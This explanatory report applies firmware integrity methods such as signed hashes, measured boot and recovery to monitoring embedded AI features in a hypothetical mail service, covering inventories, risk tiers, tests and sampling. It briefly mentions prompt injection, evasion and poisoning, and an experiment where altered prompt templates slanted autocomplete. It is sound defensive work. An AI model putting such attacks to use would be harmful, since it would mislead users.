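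Many makers of storage drives had added checks by 2020, after researchers revealed attacks on drive firmware in 2015, and the department saw a similar trend in PCs. Components from different makers can use a common standard, SPDM, to prove their identity and show that nobody has tampered with their firmware. PQShield's *Post-quantum security in platform management* describes the standard as widely adopted, although PQShield sells products for it. The Open Compute Project (2023), in which technology companies share designs for data centres, added SPDM to its specification for checking the parts of a server.

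But the old fault has also reappeared in Lenovo webcams, which did not properly verify firmware signatures. NIST's US vulnerability database published the entry, *CVE-2025-4371*, in August 2025. This time Lenovo could fix the fault, and did so in firmware version 4.8.0, according to SecurityWeek. There seems to be no public count of the components that still lack the check. At a workshop in January 2026, hardware specialists were still asking for common terms, compatible ways of establishing trust and wider use of attestation, according to NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026).

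### Protection, detection and recovery

In May 2018, NIST published the final version of its main guidelines on the subject, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Special Publication 800-193; Regenscheid, 2018). The guidelines are organised around protecting firmware from unauthorised changes, detecting such changes and recovering from them. The 2017 draft explains how each of these depends on a root of trust, an element that a system has to rely on because nothing else could detect its misbehaviour.

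| Principle | What the component does | What its root of trust provides |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Accepts an update only if the signature is valid | The public keys and the code that checks signatures |
| Detection | Checks its firmware before running it | The information needed to recognise corrupted firmware |
| Recovery | Replaces corrupted firmware with an authentic version | The code that carries out the replacement |

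Manufacturers usually protect a root of trust by making it impossible to change, or by verifying every change before it takes effect. The draft also requires that damage to the firmware not disable the part that detects the damage.

A simple component may have no room for its own root of trust. The draft allows it to use a stronger device's instead, as long as the two communicate securely and the stronger device itself meets the guidelines. A trackpad could rely on the laptop's main board, much as a small Copilot feature relies on the logging Microsoft built for the whole product.

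The draft guidelines cover code and "critical data", which means settings and policies that change how a device behaves and must be valid for it to work securely, such as the list of programs that a computer may start. Ordinary software sometimes legitimately needs to change this data, so requiring a signature from the manufacturer isn't always practical. The draft instead requires an administrator to authorise the change and the device to check that the new value is well formed, for example that a number falls within a permitted range.

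Automatic recovery can restore thousands of machines quickly, but it may also erase the evidence of what went wrong, so the draft recommends keeping a copy of the corrupted firmware where practical. It also warns against restoring the version whose flaw caused the problem, because it could happen again.

NIST does not appear to have revised the guidelines since 2018. Its *News & Updates* announced revisions of several other publications between late July and early November 2026, but not of these guidelines. *Hardware Security* (2022), a NIST list of publications last updated in April 2026, doesn't include a new edition either. The principles are still in use. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency*, part of an open specification for hardware roots of trust, adopts all three, though its sections on applying them are still marked "TBD".

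### Measured boot, step by step

Computers can check firmware at start-up using Secure Boot or measured boot. The UEFI Forum, the industry group behind the UEFI standard, defines Secure Boot as a feature that checks signatures and consults lists of permitted and revoked programs. It stops any program that fails the check. Measured boot records what the computer loaded, without blocking anything, so that another machine can examine the record later.

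The record is a chain of short codes called hashes, like the hash chains that protect logs. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip, stores it in registers that software can add to but cannot overwrite at will.

1. When the computer starts, the register holds a known value, usually zero.
2. The root of trust calculates the hash of the first stage of software before running it. This hash is called a measurement.
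3. The TPM combines the measurement with the value already in the register: new value = *H*(old value, measurement).
4. The first stage runs, measures the second stage in the same way and then starts it. The process continues until the operating system is running.
5. A remote machine sends the computer a random number. The TPM signs the number together with the register's value, which proves that the answer is new.
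6. The remote machine checks the signature and compares the value with the one it expects.

The signed answer is an attestation. To trust it, the remote machine must also verify that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM, which it can do using a certificate from the chip's manufacturer.

Suppose a computer loads boot firmware, then a small loader program, then the core of the operating system. To keep the arithmetic simple, let *H* be the last two digits of 7 × (old value) + measurement. The last column shows the result if someone changes the loader, so that its measurement becomes 36 instead of 35.

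| Stage | Expected measurement | Register normally | Register with a changed loader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0 | 0 |
| Boot firmware | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Loader | 35 | 19 | 20 |
| Operating system core | 48 | 81 | 88 |

The operating system core is the same in both cases, but the final value is 88 instead of 81 because each result feeds into the next. The order also affects the final value, which would be 47 if the loader ran before the boot firmware. Someone could easily find other measurements that produce 81 with this toy function, but there is no known practical way to find such matches for the functions that real TPMs use.

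The final value shows that something changed, but not what, so the computer also sends a list of the individual measurements. The remote machine repeats the calculation on the list. If the result matches the signed value, the machine can trust the list and look for the unfamiliar entry. Checking individual measurements is more practical than keeping a catalogue of acceptable final values, because ten components with two approved versions each can produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different final values but have only 20 approved measurements.

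Measured boot is also less likely to miss something than a log a component writes about itself, because the previous boot stage measures the component before it runs.

Someone still has to supply the expected values. A 2022 NIST project showed how an organisation could verify that the parts inside a new laptop or server were genuine, partly by using information the manufacturer had stored in the machine. Without such information, an organisation can tell that two laptops differ but not which one is right.

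### Recording what firmware does

Measured boot shows which code a computer loaded, but not what the code did afterwards. Peacock, a prototype that Gorelik and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University presented in January 2026, adds a record of the code's behaviour.

Peacock has three parts. The first runs in the boot firmware and records each time a program uses one of the firmware's 65 standard services, such as loading another program or changing a stored setting. Each entry includes the requesting program, the details of the request and the result. The software hashes every entry into a TPM register. The second part runs in the operating system, collects the log and has the TPM sign the register's value. The third is a server that recalculates the value from the log. If the two values match, the server passes the log to the security team's usual alarm system. Otherwise it sends only a notice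 that the check failed.

Peacock was tested on four well-known families of malicious boot software and detected all four. This is encouraging, but a system that detected only 47% of such programs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all four. The test was also easier than real use, because the programs were already well documented and the detection rules included signs specific to them, so the result is weak evidence of how Peacock would handle a new program.

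Gorelik and colleagues ran the complete system only on virtual machines, which are simulated computers. They also installed the logging part on one physical computer to confirm that it worked there. They noticed no slowdown but wrote that other hardware could behave differently.

False alarms could be a bigger obstacle, because one of the rules also matched legitimate programs that start the operating system. At a company with 5,000 laptops that each start once a day, such a rule could produce 5,000 false alarms daily until someone listed those programs as exceptions. The researchers suggest comparing logs across many machines, since a compromised computer may stand out from the rest even if its own log looks ordinary.

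Peacock's main limitation is that it runs with the same privileges as the code it monitors. The TPM protects the entries already recorded, but Peacock can't verify anything that happened before it loaded or fully prevent interference while it runs. It also has to be part of the firmware, so wide use would depend on the manufacturers. The researchers propose collecting the logs on a separate device, which would partly separate the recorder from the software it records.

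Neighbouring components might provide that distance. NIST (2026) describes a design in which components passively observe traffic on their shared wiring, compare their observations and jointly identify a compromised part. The announcement, *Firmware-Based Monitoring for Bus-Based Computer Systems* (2026), calls the work an "important early step", so it is still a research direction rather than a product companies can install.

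### The same checks for an AI feature

A provider can apply the same method to an embedded feature by hashing everything that determines how the feature behaves:

*m* = *H*(weights, settings, thresholds, prompt template)

The weights are the model's parameters. A prompt template is the fixed text, such as an instruction to continue a sentence politely, that a language model receives with the user's words. The provider signs *m* when it approves a release, and the servers recalculate *m* before they load the feature.

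Hashing only the weights would miss some important changes. In the invented spam filter example, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.50 removed far more wanted mail without changing the model. In the experiments on biased autocomplete, the researchers created the slant through instructions to the model, so a server could load the approved weights and still produce one-sided suggestions if someone had changed the template.

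For the priority ranking in the imagined mail service, the three principles could work as follows.

| Principle | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| Protection | Lets servers load only a signed release, and keeps the signing key away from people who edit the settings |
| Detection | Recalculates the hash whenever a server loads the ranking and at intervals afterwards |
| Recovery | Keeps a complete copy of the last version that worked well |

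This check takes little computing time. The largest model that the Smart Compose team tested had about 507 million weights. At four bytes each, they take up about 2 gigabytes, which a server that hashes 500 megabytes a second can check in about four seconds. The server needs to do this only when it loads the model and at any later recheck, not at every keystroke.

The method also helps with logs. If the mail service adds a version number to each log entry, an engineer investigating the hospital's missing appointment letters can see whether the letters began to rank lower when the version changed. The number adds only a few bytes and reveals nothing about anyone's mail.

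That makes it especially useful for features that run on phones. A phone could send a signed hash of its keyboard model without sending anything its owner typed. The provider would then know if, say, 3% of phones were still running a version it had withdrawn. An exception is a model that adapts to its owner, because its hash would be unique and could identify the phone.

Some settings differ for good reasons, since users turn features on and off and providers often test two versions at once. The provider can sign a list of approved versions for its tests and leave personal preferences out of the hash. For a threshold that engineers need to adjust quickly, it can follow the draft guidelines' approach to critical data by requiring authorisation and rejecting values outside a set range. A range of 0.80 to 0.99, for example, would have stopped the change to 0.50.

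Restoring an old version is riskier for an AI feature than for firmware. Last year's trackpad firmware still works with the same trackpad, but last year's spam filter doesn't account for changes in the mail since then. The provider also has to restore all the parts together, because a threshold chosen for one model's scores may be wrong for another's. The provider should therefore keep a recent version to restore and test it on current mail before it is needed.

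### What a matching hash proves

If the hash matches and the root of trust is sound, the provider knows that the server loaded the approved model with the approved settings, but not whether that model behaves well. Some components with valid signatures have turned out to be faulty.

| Fault | Does the hash reveal it? |
|---|---|
| An engineer changes a threshold outside the release process | Yes |
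| A file becomes corrupted on one server | Yes |
| Some servers keep running an old version | Yes |
| An approved update ranks one hospital's letters too low | No, but it shows which version was running |
| Spammers change their methods and the filter becomes less accurate | No |
| An autocomplete has favoured one side of an issue since launch | No |

The faults in the first three rows happen when the running feature differs from the approved one, while those in the other rows happen when the feature is exactly what the provider intended to run. The gender bias that the Smart Compose team found is of the second kind, because it was in the model's weights. Signing the model earlier would not have revealed the bias, since a signature only verifies that the weights haven't been altered since signing.

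No public figures seem to exist on whether faults in embedded features more often come from tampering or occur without it. The best-documented cases in mail and search, such as the missing crisis referrals, concern what a feature did in ordinary use, with no sign of tampering. Integrity checks are worth having because they take few resources and can rule out tampering as an explanation, but a provider that relied on them alone would probably miss many of the faults that matter to users.

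Customers would also benefit from knowing about approved changes, which an inventory kept by product name can miss. If suppliers published a version number for each AI feature, the customer's software could detect a new number and prompt the feature's owner to review the feature again. The customer couldn't judge from the number whether the change was an improvement, and would have to trust the supplier to report the number honestly. Attestation could reduce the need for that trust, but only if the customer could get the expected values from someone other than the supplier.

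### Models that keep learning

Checking a model's hash against a fixed expected value works only if the model stays the same between releases. If a model adjusts its weights as people use it, its hash changes after the first adjustment. The hash also doesn't show how large the change was, because altering one weight by a millionth produces a completely different hash, just as replacing the whole model does.

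The personal weights in a ranking like Priority Inbox can't be checked against a fixed value. A provider can sign the weights that all users share, but it can't approve a new expected value every time a user's personal weights change.

One solution is to let the model learn only in scheduled batches. A provider that retrains a filter every night would sign 365 versions a year, which a computer can do easily. But if the computer signs whatever the training produces, the signature shows only where the version came from. It is evidence of quality only if each version has to pass a test first, and a nightly test has to be short.

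Another approach is to record every adjustment to the model in a chain, as measured boot does with each stage of startup. An auditor could then repeat the training from the original model and check whether the result matches the current one. But this requires keeping the data behind every adjustment, and in a mail service those data describe how people deal with their mail.

A provider can also sign the parts that don't change, such as the shared weights and the training code, and limit how far the personal weights may move. The limit should apply to each weight separately. Suppose that a ranking has 400 personal weights, and one of them, for mail from a particular hospital, falls by 2. The average change across all the weights is only 0.005, which looks harmless. But if the hospital's letter previously had a score of 0.5, its new score is −1.5, and the formula for Priority Inbox turns these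 scores into probabilities of

1/(1 + *e*^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62 and 1/(1 + *e*^(1.5)) ≈ 0.18

The estimated chance that the patient will act on the letter has dropped from 62% to 18%, so the ranking may place the letter far down the inbox. A limit of 0.5 on each weight would have kept the estimate at 50% or above. It would also make the ranking adjust more slowly when a patient really has changed hospitals and no longer wants the letters.

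## A monitoring plan for small AI features, and what it would miss

An integrity check passes a feature that was already faulty when the provider approved it, so the provider also needs methods from banking, government purchasing and computer security. The table shows a possible plan for the imagined mail service's spam filter, priority ranking and suggested text.

| Step | What the mail service does | Where similar practice exists |
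|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Lists each feature separately and names its owner | Banks, and security teams for equipment |
| Risk tier | Decides how much checking each feature gets | Banks |
| Version check | Confirms that servers run the approved release | Firmware security |
| Minimal record | Stores the version and the result for each message, but no text | Security logs |
| Scheduled tests | Runs inputs with known right answers | US government purchasing |
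| Sampled review | Asks people to judge a random sample of real results | Banks, which compare models' outputs with what later happened |
| Off switch | Disables or replaces a faulty feature | Banks' contingency plans |

Each of the seven steps has a precedent, but there seems to be no public trial of all seven together on features like these, so the claim that they would work well together is an inference. The thresholds and sample sizes in the examples are illustrative.

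### One entry for each feature

TechTarget's *How AI leaders can build an AI feature inventory* recommends keeping a list with an entry for each feature, to catch those that arrive inside an existing product. It also recommends making one team accountable for the whole list and having other departments contribute what they know.

The specialists TechTarget interviewed disagree about how long an entry should be. Richa Taldar, a product manager at Walmart, would include costs, contract dates, known risks and measurable outcomes. Allan Dabre, who leads AI risk work at the accounting firm PwC, would limit it to five kinds of information, because he expects a longer form to go out of date within two months. Neither offers measurements, but the many incomplete entries in the federal inventories support Dabre's view.

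A short entry for the ranking could list the head of the inbox team as the owner and put the ranking in the middle risk tier. It could also record that the ranking affects ten million recipients and everyone who writes to them, that it last changed on 3 March, and that the inbox shows the newest messages first if the ranking is turned off.

### A rule for risk tiers

A model's risk tier determines how closely an organisation checks it. A simple rule for setting the tier could give a feature up to two points each for reach, influence on decisions and reversibility.

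| Points | Reach | Influence | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fewer than 1,000 people | Offers something that a person can ignore | The person sees an error and can undo it at once |
| 1 | 1,000 to 1 million people | Affects what people notice or consider | Someone can undo an error after discovering it |
| 2 | More than 1 million people | Acts before anyone sees the result | Nobody can undo an error, or people usually discover it too late |

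A total of 0 to 2 puts a feature in the low tier, 3 or 4 in the middle tier, and 5 or 6 in the high tier. If the mail service has ten million users, its three features score as follows.

| Feature | Reach | Influence | Reversibility | Total | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | High |
| Priority ranking | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Middle |
| Suggested text of a few words | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Low |

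The low tier would get an inventory entry, a version check, basic counts and a short test before each release. The middle tier would add a record for each message and regular comparisons between groups of senders. The high tier would also get continuous sampling and a rehearsed fallback.

Suggested text stays in the low tier only while the suggestions are short. In the autocomplete experiments, longer one-sided suggestions shifted opinions, apparently without most people noticing. If the mail service began to suggest whole arguments, influence and reversibility would each rise to 1 and the feature would move to the middle tier. The owner should recalculate the score whenever the feature changes.

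Adding points lets a small reach offset severe harm. A tool that permanently deletes records at a clinic with 500 patients scores 0 + 2 + 2 = 4, which puts it only in the middle tier. Any feature that scores two points each for influence and reversibility should therefore go in the high tier, regardless of its total. Someone other than the owner should also confirm the score, since a lower score means less work for the owner.

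### What banks have to list

Banks have long kept lists like this because a faulty model can lose them money. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators replaced guidance from 2011 with a more flexible version. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes an inventory as "common industry practice" and says that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

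Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), expects more. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025) takes effect in May 2027.

| Question | US guidance | Canada's E-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Which institutions does it concern? | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets | All federally regulated financial institutions, in proportion to their size and risk |
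| Does it cover AI? | Yes, except generative AI and agents | Yes, under a broad definition of a model |
| Which models belong in the inventory? | The bank decides | Every model with more than negligible risk |
| What happens to minor models? | The bank may simply identify them, monitor their performance and watch for changes that would make them important | The institution keeps six basic facts about each one, and approves and tracks any exemption from the other requirements |

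The six facts are an identifier, a name with a short description, a risk rating, the owner, the developer, and the model's origin, such as a supplier. For riskier models, OSFI adds eleven more, including the version, known limitations and the date of the next review. During consultation, some respondents asked for a narrower definition of a model, but OSFI kept it "intentionally broad".

The American guidance can cover a priority ranking that calculates a score for a bank's e-mail, since that is a statistical model, though most banks would probably judge it immaterial. The guidance excludes text suggested by a language model because it is generative, so the bank has to rely on its general risk controls. In Canada both features would probably count as models, and the bank would record at least the six facts about each. KPMG reports that the US regulators plan to ask for information about AI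 models, including generative ones, which could lead to further guidance.

Both regulators judge a model partly by how an institution uses it. The Federal Reserve notes that similar models can pose different risks at two banks. Likewise, the ranking may be a convenience in a design studio but can hide a court deadline in a law firm. A customer should therefore assign its own tier instead of copying the provider's.

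The Federal Reserve also recommends considering the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions. For example, the mail service's filter and ranking may both rely on a sender's reputation. If a hospital moves to a new mailing company with no reputation yet, the filter could hide some of its letters while the ranking puts the rest too low. An inventory that lists shared inputs would show the owners of both features this connection.

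This evidence doesn't prove that inventories reduce errors, since neither document reports a comparison between banks with and without them. Banks can also usually calculate a loss in money, whereas no one charges a mail service for a missed appointment.

### A record small enough to keep

If each of the ten million users receives 50 messages a day, storing 20 bytes per message would take 10 gigabytes a day, or about 1.8 terabytes in six months, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Twenty bytes is enough for a message number, the sender's group, the model version, the score and the final position. The mail software should write this record, not the model.

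A model that suggests text runs much more often. If each user writes five messages a day and the model runs 300 times per message, the same kind of record would grow by 300 gigabytes a day. The service could instead count the suggestions it displays and the ones people accept, and store details for one run in 1,000, which would take up about 0.3 gigabytes a day.

### Test inputs with known right answers

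The record shows what a feature did, but somebody still has to judge whether that was right. Scheduled tests make that judgment easier because the tester decides on the right answer in advance.

OMB's memo on buying AI requires contracts to let an agency evaluate an AI system regularly, for example every three or six months. An agency that runs its own evaluation must choose test data that resembles the data in real use and that the supplier should not be able to see. A supplier that knew the test messages could adjust its model to pass them without improving it for other mail. The memo exempts common products such as an ordinary mail service, but a provider can use the same method voluntarily.

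| Feature | Test input | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Genuine appointment letters and invoices, mixed with known spam | Genuine messages in the inbox, spam in the spam folder |
| Priority ranking | Pairs of messages, such as an appointment letter and a shop's sale announcement | The appointment letter ranks higher |
| Suggested text | Neutral openings on disputed subjects | No abusive suggestions, and no lean towards one side beyond a set limit |

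The number of test messages depends on the size of the fault. If a filter wrongly removes a share *f* of some kind of message, the chance that *n* test messages include at least one error is

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the filter removes 10% of one hospital's letters, 29 test letters have a 95% chance of revealing the fault. Detecting an error rate of 0.05%, the figure Google gave for Gmail in 2015, with the same confidence takes about 5,990 messages. A provider could test 1,000 groups of senders with 29 messages each, and at a twentieth of a second per message the test would take about 24 minutes. The messages have to differ, because 29 near-copies of one letter provide little more evidence than a single copy.

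The service needs both fixed and recent test messages. If the answers to the fixed messages change, the change must come from the feature or the information it relies on. But a filter can keep passing those tests while real senders change their habits, so the service should regularly add recent messages, ideally from users who volunteer them.

The ranking is also hard to monitor because its results depend on each person's history. The provider can test the weights all users share and set up some test accounts with typical histories, but those accounts cannot represent ten million people.

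### A random sample of real mail

Sampled review can find faults that the test designers did not anticipate. For the spam filter, the service could ask 1,000 randomly chosen users each day to mark three messages from their spam folders as spam or not spam.

Suppose that 0.5% of the hidden messages are normally wanted. A daily sample of 3,000 hidden messages would contain about 15 wanted ones, or about 45 if a faulty update tripled the rate. An alarm set at 27 would go off by chance on less than 1% of days and would catch the tripled rate on more than 99% of them. With a sample of only 300, the expected count would rise from 1.5 to 4.5, and an alarm set at five would miss the change about half the time.

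Among ten million users, each person would receive such a request about once every 27 years. If only one user in ten answered, the service would have to send ten times as many requests, but each person would still receive one only about every three years. Those who answer may differ from those who don't, so the sample is better for detecting a change than for measuring the exact error rate. It also excludes messages that the filter blocked before they reached any folder.

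The service could check the ranking by asking users whether an important message was too far down the inbox. Suggested text is harder to sample because people may write sensitive things and delete them before sending, so the plan relies on tests for that feature.

### Switching a feature off

Finding a fault helps only if someone can act on it. OMB encourages agencies to require suppliers to return to an earlier version if a new one fails to meet performance standards. OSFI expects institutions to plan for models that deteriorate or fail, and to keep retired models for a time as a possible fallback.

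Suggested text is easy to switch off, since people can type without it. Sorting the inbox by newest first can replace the ranking. The spam filter needs an earlier version or a simpler filter ready to take over, because inboxes would otherwise fill with spam.

The inventory entry should name someone who can switch to the fallback at night or on a holiday, and state which test results would justify switching. The service could rehearse by moving one user in 1,000 to the fallback for an hour, which could reveal, for example, that the old filter no longer works with the current mail software. Neither OMB nor OSFI describes such a rehearsal for features of this kind, so this suggestion is an inference from contingency planning.

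### How a buyer learns about a new feature

A business that buys the mail service cannot run all these checks, and may not know that the provider has added a feature. It might get some information from a software bill of materials, a structured list of the components in a product. A version for AI would also list the models and the datasets used to train or test them.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) proposed 50 items for such a list. They include each model's producer, version, known limitations and date of last update, and a hash for checking that the model is the right one. The items are not mandatory. The group says a list is "not sufficient" by itself and must be used with other security tools, such as software that looks for known flaws.

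In *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), Allan Friedman and Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, support the idea but consider the G7 list too vague in places to serve as a minimum. They warn that without an agreed minimum, companies may collect expensive information of little use. They also expect gaps in the lists, because many large AI developers treat their training data as a trade secret. They propose recording those gaps as "known unknowns", so that a buyer doesn't take a blank field to mean there is no problem.

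Comparing two monthly lists would reveal a new model or a new version. It might not reveal a new feature, because a supplier can build one from a model already on the list. Friedman and Leiserson also point out that a bill of materials describes what a system contains but cannot fully capture how it behaves.

Contracts can fill part of this gap. OMB tells agencies to consider requiring suppliers to give notice before adding AI features to products the agencies have already bought. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, has since developed a contract clause for language models. A June 2026 draft required 30 days' notice of important changes, and notice within seven days of changes that made a model significantly more biased or less safe, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). The draft did not apply to language models embedded in common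 commercial products (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

GSA issued the clause around 1 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) advises private buyers to copy the clause by requiring notice of a new model, access to it and a chance to test it. That is sound advice for large customers, but a small firm has little power to change a mail provider's contract. If the final clause keeps the draft's exemption, federal buyers of ordinary mail software will not get this notice automatically either.

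A supplier's disclosures may also be incomplete. LaCasse, in *How shadow AI and hidden subprocessors are challenging governance and compliance efforts*, reports on a review of 2,400 business software providers that advertise AI. In their data protection documents, 63.6% did not properly disclose that another AI company processed data for them. The figure comes from DataGrail, which sells privacy software, and concerns undisclosed suppliers, not undisclosed features. It is still a reason to check a product's settings and release notes each month as well as reading the contract.

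### Cost and false alarms

The main cost of this plan is staff time; storage and computer time are minor. If a company has 100 embedded features and spends 15 minutes on each every quarter, keeping the inventory current takes 25 hours a quarter. At an hour each, it takes 100 hours, which a small company may reasonably decide are better spent on other work.

Tiers reduce this work, and so does leaving most of the testing to the provider. If 5,000 customers each spent ten hours testing the same spam filter, they would spend 50,000 hours largely repeating the same tests. The provider could test it once and publish the results. Customers would then have to trust the provider, so a few large buyers or an independent laboratory should repeat some of the tests.

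False alarms could waste even more time. With the earlier example's 1,000 groups of senders and 5% false alarm rate, a weekly comparison produces about 50 false alarms. The service can reduce the number by investigating only when the same group triggers an alarm two weeks in a row:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a week

If a single weekly test detects a real fault 80% of the time, a rule that requires two detections in a row will catch the fault within two weeks only 64% of the time, but within four weeks about 90% of the time. The delay may be acceptable for a ranking feature. A spam filter that suddenly hides all of a bank's security warnings needs a separate, immediate alarm. The calculation also assumes that the weekly errors are independent, and they aren't if a long school holiday changes how people read mail for several weeks.

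### Privacy and more dangerous systems

The per-message record contains no text, but it can still expose private information. Its message numbers can be traced to individual mailboxes, and regular mail from a cancer clinic suggests that the recipient is ill. A provider can reduce this risk by keeping separate weekly totals for each sender, without any recipients. These totals can show that a hospital's letters have begun to rank lower, so the provider can restrict access to the per-message record and delete it after six months. OMB's memo similarly lets suppliers collect and keep government data only when reasonably necessary for the contract. Some risk remains, and a service for journalists or doctors might decide that even six months is too long, though it would then be unable to explain some complaints.

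Another objection is that monitoring small features distracts from more dangerous systems. An AI agent that can move money or delete files deserves attention before a spelling corrector does. Kevin Schawinski, who runs the AI governance company Modulos, told TechTarget that an office copilot and an autonomous agent are "very different animals". He recommends separate records for agents that cover their permissions, their tools and what they can do without approval.

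The objection is right that an organisation that cannot yet monitor its agents should do that first and give its low-tier features little more than an inventory entry. But compiling the inventory can also turn up agents that arrived in a software update. The objection is weaker for high-tier features, since a filter that can hide any message from ten million people is not obviously a smaller concern than an agent that one department uses to book travel.

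### Gaps that would remain

Most of these steps are meant to catch accidental faults, but some people try to mislead AI models on purpose. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies such attacks and distinguishes predictive models, such as a spam filter or ranking, from generative ones, such as suggested text. For both kinds, it groups attacks by whether they make a system unavailable, corrupt its results, expose private information or enter through the supply chain, and for generative models it adds misuse as a fifth group.

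Three classes in the classification matter most for the mail service. Evasion misleads a predictive model through its inputs, prompt injection is the equivalent for generative models, and poisoning corrupts a model or its training data. The classification leaves out errors that no attacker caused, so it doesn't cover most of the faults in this table.

| Gap | What reduces it | What is left |
|---|---|---|
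| Unlisted features | An entry for each feature, notices from suppliers, and monthly checks of settings | Features that no notice or setting mentions |
| Silent supplier changes | Version numbers, contract terms and fixed tests | Changes that affect nothing in the tests |
| Faults visible only in aggregate | Comparisons between groups, and counts of which side suggestions favour | Groups that are very small or that nobody thought to compare |
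| Approved but flawed models | Independent review, a list of known limitations, and samples of real results | Flaws that reviewers overlook or consider acceptable |
| Expired records | Longer storage for higher tiers, and weekly totals kept for years | The individual cases behind an old total |
| Deliberately misleading inputs or training data (evasion, prompt injection and poisoning) | Tests that outsiders cannot influence, repeated after every retraining, and records of where training data came from | Attacks unlike anything in the tests, and damage to a few people |

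Faults that affect small groups are hard to detect even without an attacker. Suppose that a village clinic sends ten letters a week, that recipients normally open 60% of them on the first day, and that a faulty ranking halves this to 30%. An alarm that goes off when recipients open two or fewer on the first day has about a 1% chance of a false alarm in a normal week, but only a 38% chance of catching the fault in a week when it is present. After ten weeks, the provider can compare about 30 opened letters with the usual 60, which is clear evidence of a fault, but by then the ranking has misplaced 100 letters. A hospital that sends 1,000 letters a week would provide equally clear evidence within days.

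Other flaws may persist because somebody already knows about them and has approved them. OSFI allows an institution to use a model with known weaknesses if it has safeguards or can justify the decision. This is sensible because every model has some weakness, and waiting for a perfect spam filter would leave people without one. But a justification can become outdated. If the provider accepted a higher error rate for a language that 1,000 of its users wrote in, it should reconsider when that number reaches 100,000.

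The gap left by expired records is the easiest to narrow. Weekly totals for 1,000 groups, at 20 bytes each, take up about a megabyte a year, so the service could keep them for decades. An engineer could then see that a hospital's letters had been sinking for three years, but the messages that might explain the decline would be gone from the detailed record.
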